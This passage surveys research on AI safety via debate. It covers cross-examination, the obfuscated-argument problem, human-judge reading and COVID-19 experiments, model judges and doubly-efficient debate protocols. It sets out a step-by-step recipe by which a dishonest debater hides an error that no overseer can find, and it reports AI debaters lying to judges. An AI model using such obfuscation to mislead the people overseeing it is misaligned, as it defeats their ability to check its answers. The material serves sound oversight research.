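With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice when session 5 takes place and another copy when session 9,000,000 takes place. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so to answer consistently, Alice has to settle on a whole timetable in advance. If no timetable works, hers must contain a clash. Bob has unlimited computing power and knows how Alice will answer, so he asks about the two sessions that clash, and the judge sees that they overlap. If Alice answers at random, Bob repeats a question until two copies contradict each other. If she has a timetable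 that works, Bob can't find a clash.

NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, so this extends the 2018 theorem. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether real models could play this way and whether limits would favour the liar. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination creates a game with no equilibrium, because a liar wants to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with its own copies. If so, the theoretical guarantees wouldn't apply. Researchers kept using cross-examination anyway, and a form of it appears in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

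### An error that neither side can find

Barnes came across a different problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to claim that the water from one pipe would go further. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

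The honest side could still have brought up perpetual motion, but then the judge would have had to decide which of two whole arguments was stronger. Debate is supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano later called arguments like this obfuscated. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into steps so that both debaters know it contains an error but neither can find it. A few bad steps are enough to make the conclusion wrong, and there are too many steps to search. Bob can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being false.

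The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. One debater, Bob, runs such a test and proves that it is reliable. Both debaters now know that such factors exist, but neither can find them.

Alice picks a number X and makes two claims.

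1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. Alice can split each claim into claims about smaller ranges, and Bob will have the same trouble with those. She can also say that Bob's proof contains a mistake somewhere, and that she can't find it either.

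Barnes and Christiano offer this only as an illustration and don't think it would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while Bob's failure to find a factor would be weak evidence that none exists. They worry about arguments where the judge can't see such a difference.

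### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for obfuscated arguments.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that assuming it would help you if it is false.
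4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the new claims, and keep going.

After enough rounds, you are either defending something true or have collected many false assumptions that help your case.

In formal logic, the recipe can produce an argument with exactly one false claim, which neither debater can identify. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can check and that has a 50% chance of being true. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first claim is false. If A is true, only the second is false, because F is false even though A is true.

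She can split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Defending the other original claim in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and as far as the debaters know, any of them could be the false one.

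Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden error. A judge who checks k different steps at random has a k in 1,000 chance of finding it. Running k debates may be less effective. If Bob guesses which part of the argument to pursue, each debate ends at a random step, and different debates may end at the same one, so the chance of finding the error is 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

| k | Check k different steps | Run k debates with random choices |
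|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 39.4% |
| 950 | 95% | 61.3% |

Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 such debates. Letting Bob pay to choose the next topic doesn't help either, because he doesn't know which one to choose.

The same trick works on the prime-counting debate from 2018. Barnes and colleagues called this difficulty the "long computation problem" in their first report. Suppose both debaters know the exact total but can only estimate the count in most smaller ranges. Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly as she splits the range. After three splits, each part is only one too high. The estimates aren't precise enough to reveal an error that small, so Bob has to guess where to look from then on. By the time the ranges are small enough to count exactly, he has probably ended up in one where Alice's count is right.

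### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge who distrusts long arguments whenever their author can't rule out an error will also distrust some honest experts, who sometimes need long arguments and can't always promise that every step is right. If Bob is such an expert, Alice can say that his argument probably contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't.

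Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is also correct. If the judge starts out thinking that a thousand-step argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error, checking 100 different steps and finding nothing wrong should raise the judge's confidence that it is flawless from 50% to only about 53%.

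Barnes and Christiano considered two other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and found problems with both. The first was to check whether an argument follows the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. Obfuscated arguments don't, but honest ones may not either, because experts often take intuitive shortcuts that they have to replace with something longer for a judge who doesn't share the intuition. The second was to check whether an argument is long and has many steps that all have to hold, as obfuscated arguments tend to. The honest arguments they wrote out for comparison were also like this. One about physics had about thirty claims with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

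Bob could try to debate whether Alice's argument is suspicious, which works if he can explain his suspicion. A physicist may have learned from solving many problems that thinking about energy usually gives a cleaner solution than adding up forces, but that experience is hard to put into an argument for a novice. Barnes told Filan that a judge might have some sense of what looks suspicious in mechanics, but would have none in quantum physics.

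As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" the effect and that other people shouldn't necessarily believe it yet.

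Barnes also thought that failing to reproduce the effect with people might not be very reassuring. People don't usually think this way and may be bad at it, while AI systems trained to win debates would have a strong incentive to get good at it. That seems to me a good reason for caution, but it also makes the claim harder to refute with human experiments.

### Why limited debaters only get to MA

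Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP with a checker who can toss coins. Merlin gives Arthur a written proof, and Arthur checks it in limited time with the help of random choices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a question as being in MA if, when the answer is yes, Arthur accepts some polynomial-length proof with a probability above 2/3, and when the answer is no, he accepts any polynomial-length proof with a probability below 1/3.

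The connection with debate is easiest to see when every step of an argument has to be true. Bob is useful because he can steer the debate towards the false step. If he doesn't know where it is, he can do no better than pick a step at random, which the judge can do without him. Alice then only has to write out her argument, and the judge checks it at random, as in MA. Alice has limited time too, so her argument can't be exponentially long.

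A judge with enough time to find the error by random checks doesn't need a debate. Both debaters could instead write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

Barnes told Filan that proving the general result had become "a bit of a headache" and that the researchers weren't sure they had it all right. The MA limit is less well supported for arguments that offer alternatives, because the reasoning is less clear when one part can fail without invalidating the rest.

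Independently of the proof, Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can explain step by step to a layperson. A physicist's concepts shorten the reasoning, but the physicist may trust those concepts because of years of experience. Without them, the argument can become so long that the physicist can no longer find its mistakes.

### What was already known, and what they gave up

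Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out the general problem several years earlier, namely that the best moves in a debate might take too much computing power to find. The 2018 paper stated its assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and it also raised the question of whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw". In July 2020, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* noted that debate reaches a smaller class of problems if one doesn't assume optimal play.

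According to Barnes and Christiano, the new finding was how often a dishonest debater could create this situation in an ordinary-language debate, and how hard it was to distinguish from honest play. Their experience suggested that liars might have a general strategy for exploiting the problem, which might otherwise have been confined to unusual questions, such as those from cryptography.

The researchers had hoped that debate could check any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps people could understand, even if the whole argument was exponentially long. They knew that real debaters would have limited computing power, but thought AI systems might represent a huge argument in clever ways that let them find the parts worth showing to a judge. By December 2020 they considered this hope "overly optimistic". Debate might still check arguments too long for an unaided person, but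 those arguments might have to be small compared with the computing power used in training.

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported claims. This works for arguments short enough to write out, but it doesn't get around the MA limit.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to learn how to trust what a model has learned from data without making it justify everything in a debate. Christiano had been working on an idea for this called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation, which Barnes explained to Filan using pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, a model may learn to identify huskies by the snow. The proposed method searches for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly and seem sensible to them. People would reject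 "label it a husky if there is snow" in favour of a description of the dog. They then use the accepted instructions to label new pictures, and the model learns from those labels.

This might let a debater appeal to a rule learned from thousands of examples without going through them all again. But Barnes said the researchers didn't yet have a version that seemed likely to work. A large model's knowledge may not fit into instructions that people can read, and the instruction "copy whatever the model says" would score very well on the training pictures.

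The other option was to use debate only for arguments in which debaters can reliably find errors. Such an argument might be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument can fail only when at least 100 steps are false, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a false step. Later researchers pursued this approach with protocols for debaters with limited computing power. Some of this work, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), set conditions on how stable an argument must be.

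## 2022 to 2026: experiments with human judges

Barnes and Christiano had come to doubt that debate could handle arguments whose errors nobody can find, but their physics trials produced no accuracy figures. In 2022 a group based mainly at New York University began measuring how often judges reach the right answer. It chose questions about short stories because all the evidence is in the text, where a debater can always find it.

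### The reading test

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a multiple-choice reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The people who wrote and checked the questions had read the whole passage. Other people, working under a tight time limit, could answer only half of the questions, so skimming and searching for keywords often fail. The language models of the time got 55.4% right, and people got 93.5%.

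The test suits debate experiments because each question has an agreed answer that debaters can learn by reading the story but judges can't quickly look up. Most of the passages are old science fiction stories, so judges are unlikely to know the answer already. For the debates, researchers cut the four options to two, the right answer and a wrong one that had tempted other readers.

### Quotations helped, arguments didn't

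*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) tested a very simple version of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the answers the researchers gave them, about half of which were wrong. They had 500 characters per argument and attached one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, which gave those defending wrong answers a reason to mislead.

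The 194 judges were online workers who earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer. They had 90 seconds to search the story and choose an answer. They were given only the story for some questions, the story and the writers' quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but whether they had read the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they didn't trust the arguments.

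Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have failed because their writers worked independently and didn't point out flaws in each other's cases, so debate might need several turns. They thought the time limit was a less likely cause, since judges in pilot tests did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

That October, the group tested its suggestion in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring ten writers to rebut the arguments from April. One question was about an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is that the ship mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed out that the masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged,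 as bounty hunters would be. The writer of the rebuttal replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's statement that its masters want to question and examine the humans.

This time the researchers tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the best 16, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered after the arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain. They always had the story and the quotations, so the comparison isolated the effect of the arguments.

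After the rebuttals, judges with arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, while judges without arguments were right 74.8% and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without, and the share of wrong answers was almost the same. With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect.

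Two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals out of ten. The average was above seven, and those supporting right answers scored higher, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. The remedy Parrish and colleagues had proposed in April had failed its first test, and they concluded that the advantages of debate may not carry over to reading comprehension, though debate might still help with highly technical questions.

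### Taking the story away from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (November 2023), Michael and colleagues used the same reading test but hid the story from the judge, who had to rely on what the debaters wrote and quoted. This is a hidden-evidence design, like the 2018 games with digits and photographs.

Nineteen people took part, as both debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to the university's debate team and six to the research team. Most hurried readers had got the questions wrong, and answering them required more than a sentence or two of context.

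The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that they take turns. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlights real quotations so that nobody can pass off an invented one. The judge can ask questions after every round and decides when to stop. In consultancy, the consultant gets twice as much space, so the judge can see as much text per round as in a debate.

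Judges were rewarded for giving accurate probabilities, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately and assigned 50% to each answer scored −1. Before the deduction for length, assigning 90% to the right answer scored about −0.15, and assigning it only 10% scored about −3.3, which gave judges a reason to admit doubt.

The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did the arguing. People judged all of them.

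| Who argues | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debate judges also needed fewer rounds and saw less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancy. Their accuracy was fairly close to the ceiling, which Michael and colleagues put at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

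Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than someone who answered 50:50 every time and stopped immediately. Judges lost some points to the penalty for extra rounds, but they were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted less from the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3% for human debaters. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer, getting 26% of those questions wrong.

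Michael and colleagues see a trend in these results. As debaters become more skilled, debate gets more accurate (from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with people), as a method for supervising stronger AI systems should, while consultancy gets less accurate (from 80% to 74%). But neither change is statistically significant on its own, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. For instance, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may be why it lied badly. Later experiments tested the trend with more persuasive models.

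### Why the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read through every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong, and noted the reasons. A session could have several.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of the dishonest consultant. Participants shared the tip that a dishonest consultant, when asked for evidence on the other side, can say that the story contains none. In debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

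In 46% of failed debates, the honest debater didn't make good use of important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Judges also ended some debates too soon. A quarter of the failed debates ended after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements, and another 8% ended just after the judge had switched sides. Requiring one more round in such cases might prevent some of these errors. With only about 25 failed sessions of each kind, a few different verdicts would have changed these percentages noticeably.

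Judges varied a lot in ability. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and made no mistakes, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

The obfuscated arguments that had worried Barnes and Christiano weren't a significant problem here. Michael and colleagues point out that the physics debates had no quotations and a more rigid structure, and that Barnes and Christiano deliberately used tricky questions to look for the limits of debate. The subject probably matters too, because a debater who doubts a claim about a short story can reread the story.

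### Which change made the difference?

The three experiments used the same reading test, but differed in almost everything else.

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and rebuttals | As many rounds as the judge wants |
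| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Who argues | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Who judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers with the best pilot results | The debaters themselves |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | Same material without arguments | One consultant, wrong half the time |
| Result | No clear benefit | No significant effect | Ten points better |

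Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their better result. Because a debate could always go on for another round, a debater who lied always risked exposure. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. And judges couldn't read the story, so they had to pay attention to the debate, whereas the earlier judges may have learned more from skimming. (They give the earlier time limit as 90 seconds, which is true only of the April study.)

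All three explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It has no condition that bars the judge from asking questions, or lets the judge skim the story, while keeping everything else the same.

In the earlier studies, a single rebuttal did not improve judges' accuracy. Judges in the October study answered both before and after reading the rebuttals, and the share of right answers went from 72.8% to 72.2%. More time and better judges weren't enough to make arguments useful either, at least while judges could search the story. Whether they would help a judge who can't see the story remains unknown.

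Parrish and colleagues had tested whether arguments add anything to a set of quotations. Michael and colleagues instead tested whether two opposed debaters are better than a single consultant who may be lying. Debate could easily fail the first test and pass the second, because a dishonest consultant can leave out whatever hurts the case. Critics have since argued that beating consultancy is too easy.

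The 2023 experiment did not include a judge who saw only the quotations from both debaters, without their arguments, so it is unknown how much of debate's ten-point advantage came from the arguments. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, so the amount of quoted text doesn't explain the advantage. But debate gave the judge quotations chosen by both sides, and the April study had already found that such quotations help on their own.

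The timing of the data collection is another weakness. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed the consultancy format only in June. By the time the team held regular feedback sessions, participants had a lot of experience with human debates but were still learning how to judge consultants. The group of participants also changed over those months. Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain the result, and debate's advantage remained barely significant (p = 0.0487), but that check doesn't remove the effect of practice.

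### When the judge already trusts the model

Judges in the 2023 experiment started with almost no opinion about which answer was correct. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Real overseers will often start with an opinion, even if it is only that the AI system is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues tested this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The researchers had registered a tentative prediction that reading these arguments would make people more accurate.

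People were right 69% of the time without the two arguments and 73% with them, which was not a significant difference overall. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison. The version of *Confirmation bias* published in March 2026 limits the negative finding to the simple methods and settings tested. The experiment had no exchange between opponents, so it is closer to the April 2022 study than to a full debate.

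### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried that people would accept whichever argument agreed with what they already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true.

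The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and could cite reference sources. The judge gave an answer and a confidence level, took part in three rounds, and then answered again. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies on 121 claims.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

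The abstract also reports that judges with mainstream beliefs improved most, by 15.2%, but this figure is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

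Much of debate's advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges comes from their abandoning right answers less often. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge who was initially right, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

However, the experiment was a limited test of biased judges, because sceptics and mainstream believers started out almost equally accurate. A judge's general view of the pandemic was therefore a poor predictor of whether that judge was wrong about a particular claim. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a firm believer in masks might reject.

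The results broken down by judges' initial confidence are closer to the 2018 worry. When judges began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, they switched to the right one after 33.3% of debates and 41.9% of consultancies. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.29), but it gives no sign that debate corrects firmly held mistakes better than a single adviser does. Judges who began confident in the right answer were more likely to keep it after a debate than after a consultancy.

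### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs that lead to wrong answers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, and designed each pair so that a false general belief would make the false statement more attractive.

One general question was whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who think the answer is no will probably also reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the debate on this pair, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," but had not seen the point about Concorde because the two wrote at the same time.

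Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds of up to 100 words each. Neither debater knew what the judge believed. The final sample had 507 people across five conditions. Each judged one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The table divides the judges by whether their general belief about the topic was true.

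| General belief | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Among judges with a false belief, 28.9% switched to the right answer after a debate and 4.4% switched away from it. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

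The improvement is encouraging, but the debate judges had more room to improve because they began ten points below the consultancy judges. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher, but with groups of only 92 and 80 people, this difference could be due to chance. The changes within each row are also not significant once Carro and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

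Another group answered a different question on the same general topic after the debate. For instance, someone whom the debate convinced that Concorde flew passengers should also be able to tell that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. This group's accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the original question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but with 89 people, the group's accuracy wasn't significantly better than guessing.

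### How far this answers the worry from 2018

The two studies are somewhat reassuring. In both, some judges who initially held the wrong view changed their minds. Debate didn't make sceptics or people with false beliefs less accurate on average.

In the 2026 study, judges with a false belief still chose the wrong answer 55.6% of the time after a debate. That error rate is too high for training, where the judge's verdict is the reward. The dishonest side would win more often than the honest one, and training would teach models to tell these judges what they already believe.

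The beliefs were also fairly weak. Carro and colleagues deliberately picked topics that most people don't know well, and judges with false beliefs started with an average confidence of 61 out of 100. Few people care much about whether supersonic aircraft exist. People hold stronger and more political views about the pandemic, and on that topic the advantage for sceptics was small and uncertain.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues also proposed testing whether a second and third statement reduce bias. Both studies instead fixed the number of rounds at three and compared answers from before and after the debate, so they can't show whether the replies corrected the judges or the opening arguments would have been enough.

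Carro and colleagues tried another of the 2018 suggestions, a majority vote, by putting people who had judged the same debate into groups of three. The groups were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Individual judges in a similar pool were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share, and groups in which most members had a false general belief were right only 41.7% of the time.

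In another condition, judges discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. This didn't help either. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Models in the judge's place

People will not judge most training debates, so it also matters whether a model can replace them as judge. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it imitated a human participant, using a description of that person's background and beliefs that the debaters also knew.

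The results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are more mixed than the title suggests. Without added beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, worse than guessing. Three other models from OpenAI and Google didn't change significantly.

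The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate in both cases, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief.

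It is unclear what these last figures measure. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to answer from a certain point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model that sticks to a false belief may just be giving more weight to the first instruction. The results without added beliefs don't have this problem, and they suggest that developers would have to test each model as a judge before relying on it.

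Panels of model judges did no better overall. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any of the voting or discussion rules. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority gave it up. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different models, each with a different persona. The experiment changed the models and personas together, so it's unclear which helped.

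## 2023 to 2024: debate between opponents of limited computing power

The 2018 theorem and its 2020 extension assume unlimited computing power, so the honest side might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model could do. In November 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Irving, published debate protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem directly. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They called it doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge have to be efficient.

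In 2018, Irving and colleagues treated whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the claim into a requirement that an honest debater with limited time have the better chance of winning against every opponent, including one with unlimited time. They proved that some protocols meet this requirement, given certain assumptions about human judgement.

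### Human judgement as a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle because nobody can write a program that reliably tells, for example, whether a clause in a law is misleading. The oracle answers narrow yes-or-no questions, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. A procedure can consult it as often as it needs to, and each consultation counts as one step.

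A real person answers the judge's questions to the oracle. The debaters are models that instead predict what a person would say, based on what they learned about people in training, so only the judge's questions take up human time. The debaters are free to lie about their predictions.

A single AI system can often convince the judge without an opponent if the computation contains no black box. Complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s that one untrusted prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But their method needs the exact code of the computation, and the result can fail when part of the computation is a black box, or oracle. Suppose a procedure asks the oracle 1,000 unrelated questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result, so a judge who hears only from Alice has to check all 1,000, but if Bob can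 point to the false answer, the judge has to check only that one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for every procedure that uses an oracle.

### Checking a law at one clause

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the paper, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few key phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed them realised. A model that drafts laws could do the same. Having lawyers read every page would be far too expensive for a single training example.

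Suppose a model has drafted a 400-page bill. The instructions for checking it consist of 9,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause gives an agency a power that the official summary omits. Alice claims that the bill passes the check.

1. Alice writes out the whole check, including the answer she expects a person to give to each question and the conclusion that follows.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. He might pick question 6,212, about a clause that defines "road" to include the land on either side.
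3. The judge reads that clause and any earlier steps it depends on, and a person answers the question.
4. If the person agrees with Alice, she wins. If not, Bob wins.

If the bill really passes, Alice can get every step right, and Bob will have no error to point to. If it doesn't pass, her record must contain a wrong step, because a record without one would end in the correct conclusion. Bob can find a wrong step by doing the check himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from hers.

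More computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater on either side, because it can't create a mistake in a correct record or make a false record correct. Obfuscated arguments also don't arise, because both debaters can predict the human's answer at every step.

### The theorems

T is the number of steps in the full procedure, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The table leaves out constant factors.

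| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 debate | Unlimited | Polynomial | Polynomial in T |
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Writing out every step | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Writing out random steps | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The halving protocol comes from the PSPACE proof. The protocol for the bill, in the third row, is faster for the judge because the judge can read selected parts of the record, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as a form of cross-examination. The last row covers procedures that involve chance, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors.

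For a procedure of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly twenty times as much work as someone who carries out the procedure directly. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

Alice may also have to propose something to check, such as a plan and a justification for it. The theorems allow for this by adding her proposal to the material under debate. But the honest debater's time limit applies only once she has the proposal, so the theorems don't guarantee that she can find one. If a good plan exists and Alice can't find it, Bob can win even though he is wrong.

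Doubly-efficient debate stays within MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano gave in 2020 for debaters of limited computing power. It covers problems that people could in principle settle by reading the whole argument, and debate reduces how much of the argument they have to read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose to keep running debates after training, which the 2018 proposal did not include. No person would take part in these debates, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw.

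### When the steps involve chance

People often disagree about a question, so a realistic oracle has to pick a person at random and give that person's answer. Alice could then choose the chance events in her own favour, a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having the two debaters produce the randomness together.

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, say 75%.
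2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice, say 0.62 and 0.81.
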